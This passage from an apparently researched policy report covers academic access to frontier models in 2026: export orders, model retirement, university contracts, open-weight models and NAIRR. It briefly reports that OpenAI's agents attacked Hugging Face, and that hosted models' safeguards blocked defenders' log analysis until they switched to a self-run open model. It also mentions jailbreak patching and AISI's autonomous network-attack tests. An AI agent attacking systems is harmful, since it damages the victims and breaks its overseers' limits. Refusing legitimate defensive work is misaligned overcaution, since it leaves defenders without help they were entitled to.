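According to the account of Lutnick's letter in the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. It also offered government testers earlier access to some new models. These terms may make another sudden order less likely, because officials should find problems before launch. The terms include no promise to warn customers if another order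 comes.

### Government approval for GPT-5.6

OpenAI began its next release, GPT-5.6, on 26 June by offering the models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had told the government which partners were taking part. Press accounts describe more government control. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access customer by customer, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of approved organisations at around 20.

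OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The restriction was short, and by 29 July OpenAI was including GPT-5.6 models in its free seats for academics. A month's delay matters little to a historian but more to someone who tests new models for faults, because people start relying on a model as soon as it is on general sale.

### Why a nationality rule hits universities hard

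The June order covered all foreign nationals, defined as anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. This included a French doctoral student who had spent five years in Boston on a student visa. Students on temporary visas earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science, so in many laboratories the order would have covered most of the people doing the experiments.

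A professor who wanted to remove access only for the people barred from a model would have to do more than close their accounts. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to companies, warns that foreign staff may reach a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools, agents or software that automatically adopts the newest model. University laboratories often use models this way. If ten people run their experiments through one script and one API key, the AI company could not tell them apart, and the professor would have to rebuild the script to separate them.

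The simplest way to comply is to move the whole group to an older model. A professor could instead give the restricted work to the group's American members, but then a foreign student might lose her thesis topic.

Everyone lost access in June because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, which gave American customers a reason to want the order lifted. A company that could verify nationality could cut off only foreign users, who would have less political influence. Identity checks for verified access could make that easier.

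Universities outside the United States do not have that choice, because an order like this covers nearly all their staff. RUSI points out that users in allied countries can lose a frontier model overnight if the US government decides to withdraw it.

### What export law settles and what it leaves open

Commerce clearly has the power to send a company a private "is informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence for certain exports and takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

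The deemed-export rule is also well established. Under it, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein thinks the rule applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. A professor who gave a foreign student the weights of a controlled model would therefore probably need a licence.

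It is much less clear that a person who types a question into a chatbot receives any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that she probably doesn't, since she never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. It was also odd that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, to restrict foreign nationals from everywhere.

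The government's best reply is that access could slowly transfer the technology through distillation. The concern is plausible, since Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges. In response, the *Harvard Law Review* essay compares AI models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct their source code.

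Rozenshtein also raises the theory that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build a cyberattack tool. If so, an American student who showed such an answer to a foreign colleague might be exporting it. But the letter named the two models, not particular kinds of answer.

American universities usually rely on the fundamental research exclusion in export law. It covers technology that arises from research in science, engineering or mathematics, but not controlled technology supplied for the research. The researchers must also intend to publish their results and have accepted no restriction on doing so. A laboratory could therefore publish its findings from a restricted model and discuss them with foreign students, but the exclusion probably wouldn't let those students use the model.

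A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left little time for a ruling. The legal doubts did not help researchers in practice, because Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours.

In November 2026, Commerce issued a rule that restricts remote use of advanced AI chips by companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export regulations. The same rule formally removed a Biden-era control on model weights, which Commerce had already said it would not enforce, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new restriction depends on where a company or its parent is based,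 so it doesn't bar a Chinese student in Boston from using a chatbot, but it shows that Commerce is willing to regulate remote use without waiting for Congress.

### How retirement stops a result from being repeated

Companies retire old models because each one occupies machines that could serve a newer one. Suppose a political scientist has a model classify 200,000 parliamentary speeches and finds that hostile speeches rose from 10% to 13% of the total over 20 years. Two years later, another researcher tries to repeat her work:

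1. He sends the same speeches with the same instruction, but the company has retired the version she used. If her paper gives only a general model name, his requests may go to a newer version without any error message.
2. The newer model draws the line between hostile and merely rude in a different place. If it misses a quarter of the hostile speeches from the later period, 13% becomes just under 10% and the rise disappears.
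3. He wants to know which model was wrong. If she published only the totals, he can't find out, because he can't run her model on speeches that people have labelled by hand.
4. If she published every label, he can compare them with the human labels. He still can't test whether a slightly different instruction would have changed her result.

The damage from losing access to a model depends on what researchers used it for. A chemist who used a model to plan a synthesis still has a molecule that other laboratories can make and test. A proof checked by computer in Lean remains valid. Retiring a model does much more damage to research on the model itself, because the thing the paper describes is gone. The damage is intermediate for a political scientist who used a model as a measuring instrument, because her result depends on how the model measured.

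In March 2023, OpenAI gave users about three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, an early model for writing software that many researchers had used. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept Codex available to them through its Researcher Access Program.

### When the name stays and the model changes

A company can also change a model without retiring it, as happened when Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. An academic who read about Amazon's technique and tried it in July would have failed over 99% of the time because of the classifier, and might have concluded that Amazon was wrong.

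The change also affected harmless experiments. When the new classifier blocked a coding request, Opus 4.8 answered instead, so a researcher comparing models on programming tasks could have recorded some of Opus's answers as Fable's. Anthropic notified users of each switch, but a program that saved only the answers would have lost those notices. Anthropic did not publish how much more often the new classifier blocked harmless requests, so researchers could not adjust earlier results for the change.

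Fable 5 had at least four sets of safeguards in less than three months. Anthropic replaced the model's hidden limits on AI research with visible ones after two days. The cybersecurity classifier followed on 1 July, and the looser biology safeguards in August. By 1 September, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1. A paper that describes its model only as "Claude Fable 5 in summer 2026" therefore doesn't identify what was tested.

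Some changes to safeguards are necessary. OpenAI's process for GPT-5.6 is to reproduce each new jailbreak, fix it and add it to later tests. A published attack should stop working under this process, and a company would be irresponsible to leave a dangerous flaw unfixed so that academics could repeat an experiment.

### Notice periods

Advance notice lets researchers finish their experiments and run the extra checks that reviewers might request. OpenAI's existing fine-tuning customers got roughly eight months' notice. That is long enough to finish a study but often too short to get it through peer review. A year would be a better minimum for any model that companies offer to researchers.

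The company could reduce the cost of keeping an old model available by collecting requests and running them together once a week, since few people repeating an old experiment need the answer within seconds.

A notice period can't protect anyone from a government order with a 90-minute deadline. Companies could at least extend academic awards by the length of any suspension, so that a laboratory promised 12 months of access still gets all 12. Commerce could also prepare a licence for universities in advance. It readmitted trusted partners to Mythos 5 within two weeks, so it could presumably do the same for research groups whose members it had already checked.

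### Preserved versions and research archives

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This prevents irreversible loss, but researchers can't use a stored model unless someone runs it. Storing the weights costs far less than keeping machines ready to serve them.

The weights alone wouldn't be enough to repeat a test of a public product like Fable 5. A researcher would also need the classifiers, the company's hidden instructions and the rules for switching to another model, all as they were on the day of the test. The company could give each combination a dated label and return that label with every answer. This would cost very little, and researchers would know when something had changed, even if they couldn't get the old version back.

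Some old versions will contain flaws that the company has since fixed. The company could reserve those versions for vetted researchers and run the researchers' code on its own machines, as Shevlane suggested.

An outside archive of model weights would protect researchers if a company went out of business or broke its promise, but it would need strong security. A university archive could also be more exposed to restrictions based on nationality than a laboratory using an API, because the deemed-export rule applies more clearly to weights than to any other part of a model. If the Commerce Department put export controls on an archived model, the archive might have to bar its own foreign staff. Closed weights would be safer at a national laboratory than in an ordinary computer science department.

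Researchers don't need anyone's permission to save every prompt, answer, date and model version, along with any notice that the model was switched, and to publish the records that don't compromise privacy. Doing this lets others check a result, though not repeat the experiment, and it should be a condition of publication for studies that use a closed model.

### A second model for each study

Running a study on two models protects it against both retirement and a sudden order. If the political scientist gets the same trend from two unrelated models, her finding doesn't depend on either one. Her job costs about $420 with Opus 5.5 at batch prices, so a second model at a similar price would bring the total to around $840. Many projects could afford to run at least a sample of their material through a second model.

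The safest second model is an open-weight one whose file the laboratory has already saved. In June, Opus 4.8 would have been a good enough substitute for most work, but it came from the same company as the withdrawn model, and a broader order could cover several of a company's models. Another American company's model could also be restricted, since two American companies faced government restrictions in the same month.

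A university may have to approve the substitute model too. Greenberg Traurig reminds companies that switching models can require a new review of data restrictions and validation procedures. A university that takes weeks to answer a request should approve the substitute when it approves the original.

No other model can replace the one being studied when the research is about that particular model. Researchers studying why Fable 5 refuses certain questions can test a second model to learn whether the pattern is general, but they need Fable 5 to confirm the original finding. Researchers who study a particular model need preserved versions most, and so far they depend on the company to provide them.

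## Does free access give companies influence over universities?

A university that relies on one company's AI may find it expensive to leave, may drift towards research that suits the company, and may hesitate to criticise it. Objections to free access often mix these worries together, although the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. There are real contracts and prices to examine for lock-in, which occurs when changing provider becomes too expensive to be practical. Studies of influence on research topics deal with company money, and nobody appears to have measured the effect of donated model access. Contract terms show how a company could punish a critic, but not whether any company has done so.

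### How a university gets locked in

Universities become locked in to an AI provider through ordinary use. Smith (2026), in *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don’t Need AI Lock-In*, describes how staff build their routines around one platform, students learn on it, and departments create assistants inside it. The university then connects its other systems to the platform. If it later changes provider, it has to rebuild all of this, which is much harder than replacing a software licence.

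In a July newsletter, UCOP (2026), the central office of the University of California, told its staff that departments could build assistants for repetitive tasks, and that staff could connect ChatGPT to Outlook to search their email, draft replies and arrange meetings. Another company could probably offer the same features, but to switch, each department would have to rebuild its assistants, and the IT office would have to check again which data the assistants may use.

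Training and course design also make it harder for a university to switch providers. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI*, describes planning documents in which California State University counted on technology companies to provide AI training and apprenticeships. A lecturer who designs a course around tools specific to ChatGPT has to rewrite the exercises if the university switches to another product.

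The licence fee can be a small part of the cost of switching. If a university with 100,000 users changes provider and each user spends an hour, worth $30, learning the new tool, the lost time costs $3 million. Rebuilding assistants and rewriting courses would add to that.

The models themselves are easier to replace. Swift (2026), in *The moats are still shallow but the stakes are much higher*, estimates that the best closed models have stayed only three to six months ahead of open ones, and thinks the software around AI agents is even easier to swap than the models. Switching is easy for a historian who sends letters to a model through an API, since she can change a few lines of code and check the new model on a sample, but it is much harder for an admissions office that runs on a dozen connected assistants. Lock-in is therefore a bigger danger in a contract for a whole university than in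 a laboratory's free seats, provided the laboratory keeps copies of its files and instructions elsewhere.

### The dispute in Colorado

The University of Colorado announced an agreement with OpenAI on 11 February 2026 to provide ChatGPT Edu to more than 100,000 students and staff, according to Boulder Reporting Lab's *CU delays student access to ChatGPT after backlash over $2M OpenAI deal* (2026). Users pay nothing, but the university pays about $2 million for the first year, or roughly $20 per person.

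People at the University of Colorado Boulder had come to rely on ChatGPT before the contract existed. *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement* (Stevens, 2026) reports that more than 28,000 people on the campus had registered accounts with their university email addresses. Stevens presents the contract as a safer way to do what they were doing anyway. Minutes of the Boulder Faculty Assembly record the objection that citing heavy use of a product as a reason to buy it is a bandwagon argument. Stevens has the better argument about safety, because refusing to sign would not have closed those accounts. But when a university buys the most popular product because it is popular, it also makes that product harder for a competitor to replace.

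Stevens, Boulder's provost, responds to the worry about lock-in by saying that the contract doesn't exclude other tools and that the university can reconsider it every year. Annual renewal offers some protection, but the timing weakens it. The contract year began in January, according to the assembly's minutes, but the university postponed students' access until the autumn semester at the Faculty Council's request, as Axios' *CU delays ChatGPT access for students* (2026) reports. The first renewal therefore comes after about one semester of student use. The central university system paid for the first year, and the campuses are deciding how many licences to fund for the next, so they may have to pay for a service that people began to depend on when it cost the campuses nothing.

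According to Axios' *CU rolls out ChatGPT amid continuing concerns* (2026), Jed Brown, a computer scientist who co-wrote an analysis of the contract, says it is unclear when the university's student privacy agreement covers research outside class, and that the contract claims ownership of content students create. He also says that Colorado's version lacks API access, which some advanced research needs.

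The Boulder Faculty Assembly's *Synthesis of OpenAI Contract Comments* summarises what faculty wrote in an April survey. It recommends letting the contract lapse and spending the money on training and on providing frontier models to courses on request. It also objects to the university's promise to cover certain legal claims against OpenAI. Faculty chose whether to comment, so the comments don't show what most of them thought. In the same month, the assembly set aside a member's proposal to delay the Boulder launch, *Resolution to Postpone Deployment of ChatGPT Edu* (Palmer, 2026).

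### What happens at renewal

Cal State paid $17 million for its first 18 months of ChatGPT Edu and then agreed to pay $13 million a year for three more years, according to EdSource's *California State University renews controversial systemwide contract with OpenAI*. The annual price rose by about 15% while the university faced $144 million in budget cuts and a faculty petition against the deal. Cal State may have renewed because it was locked in or because it was satisfied with the product. An estimate of the cost of leaving would help distinguish between these explanations.

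| University system | People covered | Price | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | More than 100,000 | About $2 million for the first year | Three years, renewable annually |
| Cal State | More than 530,000 | $13 million a year | Three years |
| University of California | Hundreds of thousands | $1.2 million a year, with advanced models extra | One year |

The fee in the University of California's new contract with OpenAI looks very low. It covers unlimited use of the basic models, but campuses and users must buy credits for the advanced ones, at a 20% discount, according to the Los Angeles Times article *UC jumps into AI with systemwide OpenAI deal as faculty urge caution* (2026). The total cost will depend on how much demand for the advanced models grows. The one-year term limits the risk, and campuses may still use other companies' tools.

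Faculty leaders objected mainly to how the university made the decision. They had asked for a delay in October and learned of the final decision an hour before the public announcement, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). CalMatters adds that the purchasing amendment was not final when the university announced the deal. Such secrecy makes lock-in more likely, because the people who will build courses and research around a product can't ask in advance how they would stop using it.

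### Company money and research topics

Studies of industry funding show that financial ties are common, but they provide much less evidence on whether those ties change what researchers do. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. The paper compares this funding with the tobacco industry's support for favorable research, but counting grants can't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions.

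*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, and these papers increasingly cited one another. This could mean that company money draws researchers into a narrower set of topics, or that companies choose to fund researchers who already work on those topics.

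Neither study measured gifts of model access, and both used data from before the current programmes, which give free access to thousands of academics. Free access might have a weaker effect than a grant because it doesn't pay anyone's salary, but it might affect more people, including those who would never have applied to a technology company for money.

A company influences research most directly when it chooses what to support. For example, an economist studying OpenAI's market power is not eligible for its free seats. OpenAI's research credits are much more open to critical work, because the company invites proposals on how its products could be misused. Critics could plausibly get these credits, but OpenAI still chooses which of them receive any.

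OpenAI allocated its first free seats by lottery, which may have accidentally created a good way to measure this influence. If the company shared the list of applicants, independent researchers could compare the later papers of winners and losers. They could check whether the winners moved towards topics that suit ChatGPT, used competing models less, or became less critical of OpenAI.

### Can a university still judge the company?

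The University of California may soon have to test its own supplier's models. In the week it announced the OpenAI deal, its regents approved a request to the state for $200 million to start an AI institute, which would test advanced models for safety. The same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The university could still assess OpenAI honestly as a customer, but the institute's staff would need to know that their colleagues wouldn't lose access or a discount because of an unfavourable report.

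OpenAI's standard terms offer little reassurance. The *Business Terms*, in an edition that may be several years old, don't require customers to get the company's approval before publishing. But they incorporate a separate policy on sharing and publication, and any other policies OpenAI may provide in writing, so customers can become bound by rules that didn't exist when they signed.

The University of California passes such rules on to its researchers. Its 2024 contract with OpenAI requires it to give terms of use to everyone who uses the company's services, according to UC Procurement's *OpenAI* (2024). UC Davis's *UC Terms of Use for OpenAI Services* requires users to follow the publication policy and forbids them to use ChatGPT's answers to develop competing AI models.

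This ban on competing models is a problem mainly for people who study AI. A computer scientist who released a small open chatbot trained on ChatGPT's answers would probably break it. OpenAI makes an exception for models that classify data, as long as nobody distributes them. A political scientist could therefore train a classifier on ChatGPT's labels, but she couldn't share it with someone who wanted to check her results.

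OpenAI also forbids customers from trying to discover the underlying components of its systems. Yet its research programme invites proposals on the models' internal mechanisms and on what outsiders can infer about their training. OpenAI presumably doesn't intend to punish research it has asked for, but a cautious university lawyer would want written assurance of this.

The termination rules give the company even more discretion. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program Terms* allow it to end a grant immediately if it decides that the recipient's participation exposes OpenAI or anyone else to a risk of liability or harm. OpenAI could use this clause to stop a recipient who was attacking real systems. But a researcher who proves that an OpenAI product is dangerous may also expose the company to liability, and OpenAI would decide whether the clause applied.

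A researcher whom OpenAI wrongly cut off could claim little. With a few exceptions, the *Business Terms* limit each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so the limit is zero for someone who used only donated credits. The limit doesn't apply to the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI against claims arising from the customer's inputs or from use that breaks the rules. If Colorado's contract follows the same pattern, its faculty were right to describe a small chance of a very large bill.

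None of this is evidence that OpenAI has punished a university for criticism. The closest cases are the account suspensions that led researchers to propose a safe harbour, but most of those involved individuals testing models. Self-censorship would be hard to detect, because there is no record of studies that researchers decide not to propose.

### Should universities refuse?

The strongest call for refusal came from Dutch academics in June 2025. In *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, Guest, van Rooij, Suarez Estrada and colleagues (2025) asked universities to reconsider direct financial relationships with AI companies, keep AI out of their software and ban it in student assignments. They compared AI companies to the tobacco and petroleum industries and argued that scholarly discussion of AI must be free from conflicts of interest caused by industry funding.

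Guest and colleagues' point about conflicts of interest holds whether or not the products are good. Other parts of their letter are less convincing. They warn that universities are giving away data to train useless models, but OpenAI's university contracts forbid training on that data, and mathematicians have since used AI to solve open problems. Most of the letter is about teaching, where a student who avoids the work misses the point of the exercise, but a chemist who saves a week on a literature search may lose nothing.

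Other critics see the free seats as a bid for market position. IBTimes UK quotes unnamed analysts who call OpenAI's programme "a distribution play dressed as philanthropy". Anonymous quotes are weak evidence, but the description is plausible, because scientists who spend a year learning ChatGPT are likely to keep using it, recommend it to colleagues and ask their universities to buy it. The programme can still do researchers a great deal of good, so the company's motive alone isn't a reason to turn down the offer.

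Refusing free access would also have disadvantages, mostly for poorer institutions. Company scientists would still have their models and well-funded departments would buy their own access, but a lecturer at a small college would go without. An essay on the Oxford Law Blogs estimates that Oxford would have about 31,700 active users of ChatGPT Edu and assumes that each would gain $10 to $20 of value a month, or about $3.8 million to $7.6 million a year across the university. The value per user is a guess, but the university would be giving up a lot even if the true figure were much lower.

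Brown replies that free access doesn't create equality, because people who can afford more powerful tools keep their advantage. He is right, but this is a better argument for improving the free version than for abolishing it.

Defenders also point out that, by default, OpenAI does not train its models on participants' data. This protects privacy but has little to do with influence, because what the company learns from studying how participants use its models could still help it sell them the next version. The default also does not help a university that wants to leave or a researcher who fears losing an account.

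### Contract terms and award rules that would help

Universities can accept company access on conditions that make it easier to leave, the most useful being to keep at least two providers working. CalMatters describes a platform at the University of California, San Diego, where users choose between commercial models and the university's own. The University of New South Wales has bought ChatGPT Edu for more than 80,000 students and staff, and Smith reports that it is also developing an environment with several models. Smith recommends that universities control logins, permissions and data themselves, so that they can switch models without rebuilding everything. Small colleges would probably have to share such a system, because running one takes staff they don't have.

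Researchers should keep their instructions, files and results in ordinary formats outside the company's workspace. Under the *Business Terms*, OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days of the contract's end unless the law requires it to keep the data. That is a short time to move a university's work, so the contract should allow several months for export. The university should also test an export every year to check that the files are usable.

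Swift advises against exclusive multi-year deals, since abilities that are expensive today may soon be cheap elsewhere. OpenAI's standard subscriptions renew automatically unless either side gives 30 days' notice. A university should instead require an active decision to renew, made after faculty have seen the evidence on use and cost. The contract should also bar the company from suspending access because of published findings, prevent later changes to the publication rules, and let researchers appeal to an outside body.

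Disclosure would take very little effort. A paper could state, "OpenAI gave $1,000 in API credits and selected the project, but did not see the paper before publication." Universities should also publish a list of such gifts, including discounts, because readers can't otherwise tell when a department criticising one company gets free access from that company's competitor.

The best way to limit a donor's influence is to let someone else choose who gets the donated access. A company could give credits to a research funder or a group of universities, whose reviewers would award them without telling the company who had applied. The University of Toronto already awards Claude credits to its own researchers. A donor could still reduce its donation after an embarrassing study, so it should commit the full amount for several years in advance.

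## Could open models and public computers take the place of company access?

A university that runs an open-weight model on its own or public computers doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. This can fully replace company access for projects that need a capable model but not the best one, though not for research on a particular closed model. The largest open models also need more hardware than most laboratories have.

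### What a university gains

Researchers who hold a model's weights can read and change its internal states, and they can keep using the same version for as long as they have the file. A critic could rerun the political scientist's study of parliamentary speeches on exactly the model she used.

Privacy is another benefit. A hospital may refuse to send patients' records to an outside company, but a medical researcher could run an open model on the hospital's network and keep the records there. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists private hosting among the benefits of open weights. The institute's Model Transparency team uses open weights for some of its safety research.

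A university that runs an open model also needs no outside approval for its work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the defenders gave thousands of log entries from the attack to models hosted by companies, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Swift reports that the defenders completed the work with a Chinese open-weight model that they ran themselves. A university security team could be blocked in the same way during an attack, when it has no time to apply for verified access.

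Some open-weight models come with licences that restrict their use, so a university's lawyers may still need to review them. The university also takes over the job of watching for misuse, because no company will notice if a student removes the model's safeguards and asks it for help with an attack.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate is based on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap on the index was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

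A lag of this kind is the time between the release of a closed model and the later release of an open model with a similar score. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, came out in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap heavily, so the average lag is more reliable than any one comparison.

A researcher who needs an open model to replace a particular company model might wait longer than four months. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed that score eight months later. The frontier had moved little in the months after GPT-5's release, so an open model could match GPT-5 eight months after its release and still be only about five months behind the frontier.

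AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only cybersecurity. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack by themselves. One exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer such exercises, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

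| Estimate | What the test covered | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many abilities, combined into one index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months for the best open model |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
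| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, combined into one index | 6 to 7 months |

The last two estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. They suggest that four months is too optimistic for some kinds of work, but they don't prove that the gap grew during 2026, because each test measured something different. AISI also warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

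Public tests may also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show. A four-month gap would then be nearly eight months. The post adds that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because their owners often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and some hosts may run the models badly.

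Even an eight-month lag would matter little to a historian transcribing letters, since the best models of early 2026 could already do that well. It would matter much more to someone studying what the newest models can do.

### Why a finding may not hold for a closed model

Two models can give similar answers for different reasons. Their developers chose different training data, model sizes and ways of correcting bad behaviour, and companies with closed models publish little about these choices. A product like ChatGPT also adds hidden instructions and classifiers to its model.

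Suppose an interpretability researcher finds a pattern in GLM-5.2's internal states that tracks whether a user is conservative or liberal. When he removes the pattern, the model stops tailoring its answers to the user's politics. He now has a good explanation of how GLM-5.2 does this, but Claude might represent users' politics in another way, or hardly at all.

Distillation makes it harder to judge whether an open model can stand in for a closed one. It trains the open model to write like the closed one but doesn't guarantee that the two work alike inside, so similar answers are weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

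Evidence is mixed on whether findings from open models carry over to closed ones. Some attack prompts built on open models also worked on closed models, but emergent misalignment doesn't carry over reliably even between open models.

The researcher can still use GLM-5.2 to make a prediction about Claude. If the pattern responds strongly when a user mentions hunting, he can send Claude pairs of questions through the API, identical except that one mentions hunting, and see whether the answers differ. If they do, and several open models from different developers share the pattern, his explanation becomes more plausible for Claude too, but he can't confirm it without access to Claude's internal states.

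### The hardware for a trillion parameters

Some of the largest open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 family, have about a trillion parameters. A machine running such a model has to hold all of them in fast memory. The memory needed is the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes, which developers can reduce by storing the parameters less precisely. A server usually holds eight H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total.

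| Precision of each parameter | Memory for the weights | H100s needed to hold them | Eight-GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 25 | 4 |
| 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 13 | 2 |
| 4 bits | 500 GB | 7 | 1 |

The smallest practical setup is therefore one server with eight H100s, running a 4-bit version. That would leave about 140 gigabytes of memory for the text the model is working on, which is enough for a small group but might not be enough for many long documents at once. The lower precision can change some answers, so a paper should state which version the researchers used.

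Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. This makes the model faster and cheaper to run, but the machine still has to hold every parameter in memory, because the next token may use different ones.

If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the server costs $576 a day, or about $210,000 a year, which is poor value for one person. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens of agent work with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 at the developer's own prices. At that rate, a researcher whose agents process 55 million tokens a day would pay about $25 a day. Renting the server would be cheaper only if more than 20 such researchers shared it, assuming it could serve them all. Running a very large model locally makes sense mainly for a shared service, for confidential data, or for research that needs the model's internal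 states.

Training the model further takes much more memory. Ordinary fine-tuning of every parameter needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 16,000 gigabytes in total. That would fill 200 H100s, not counting working space. Researchers can avoid most of this by training a small set of added parameters, but they still have to keep the original model in memory.

The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had four GPUs for a few days, which is too little even for the 4-bit version. A model with 32 billion parameters fits on a single H100, because its weights take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits. For anything much larger, most researchers will need a shared machine.

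### What NAIRR provides

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024, gives American researchers access to computers and models. Applicants write a proposal of up to three pages, and reviewers consider proposals about once a month. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides for applicants, says that successful applicants hear back within three months and need another one to three weeks to get started. They must use the award within 12 months and make their results openly available.

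Anyone working through an eligible organisation in the United States can take part, and most of the resources don't require US citizenship. Researchers who only want to test an idea can apply for a start-up award of up to three months, and applications take about two weeks to review.

In January 2026, the publicly funded machines included 1,360 H100-generation GPUs at five sites, along with many older ones. The largest site, in Texas, had 608. Each machine also serves other users, so NAIRR researchers get only part of its time.

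NAIRR's company models come from donations. NSF lists what companies pledged for the pilot:

- Anthropic offered API access for ten researchers working on climate change.
- OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and social effects, and up to $250,000 in credits or ChatGPT accounts for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions.
- Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits, which researchers could also spend on OpenAI's models.

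In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues' slides still listed Anthropic and OpenAI among the model services, but marked the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". Nvidia had pledged $24 million of computing on its cloud service. Dahan and colleagues give no reason for the pauses in the slides, and the donations may have run out. A researcher who had planned to use one of those clouds would have had to find another.

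NSF counts more than 800 research projects since 2024, while *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives about 900 research teams and educators. Early demand was well above supply. By about spring 2025, the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects, though some of the other requests may still have been under review.

*The NAIRR Pilot*, an early analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that all the computing set aside for projects could have trained GPT-3.5 once but was not enough to train GPT-4. The total was about 3.3 million hours of GPU or server time, or around 9,400 hours per project if divided equally among 350 projects. If each of those hours were on one H100, a project could run the trillion-parameter model on eight H100s for seven weeks.

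### NAIRR's budget and legal position

The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but it is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure, according to Government Executive (2026). NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with a partner in Texas. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the money is for running and coordinating NAIRR and can't pay for research or new computers.

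The 2026 federal spending package included another $30 million for the NAIRR pilot (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The federal task force that designed NAIRR had proposed $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The $30 million is around 7% of that yearly amount.

Congress has not yet passed a law to establish NAIRR permanently. The CREATE AI Act would do so, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in the summer of 2026. But none of the AI bills that the committee passed that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, who leads the House version, said that Congress could combine the bills and vote on them in December.

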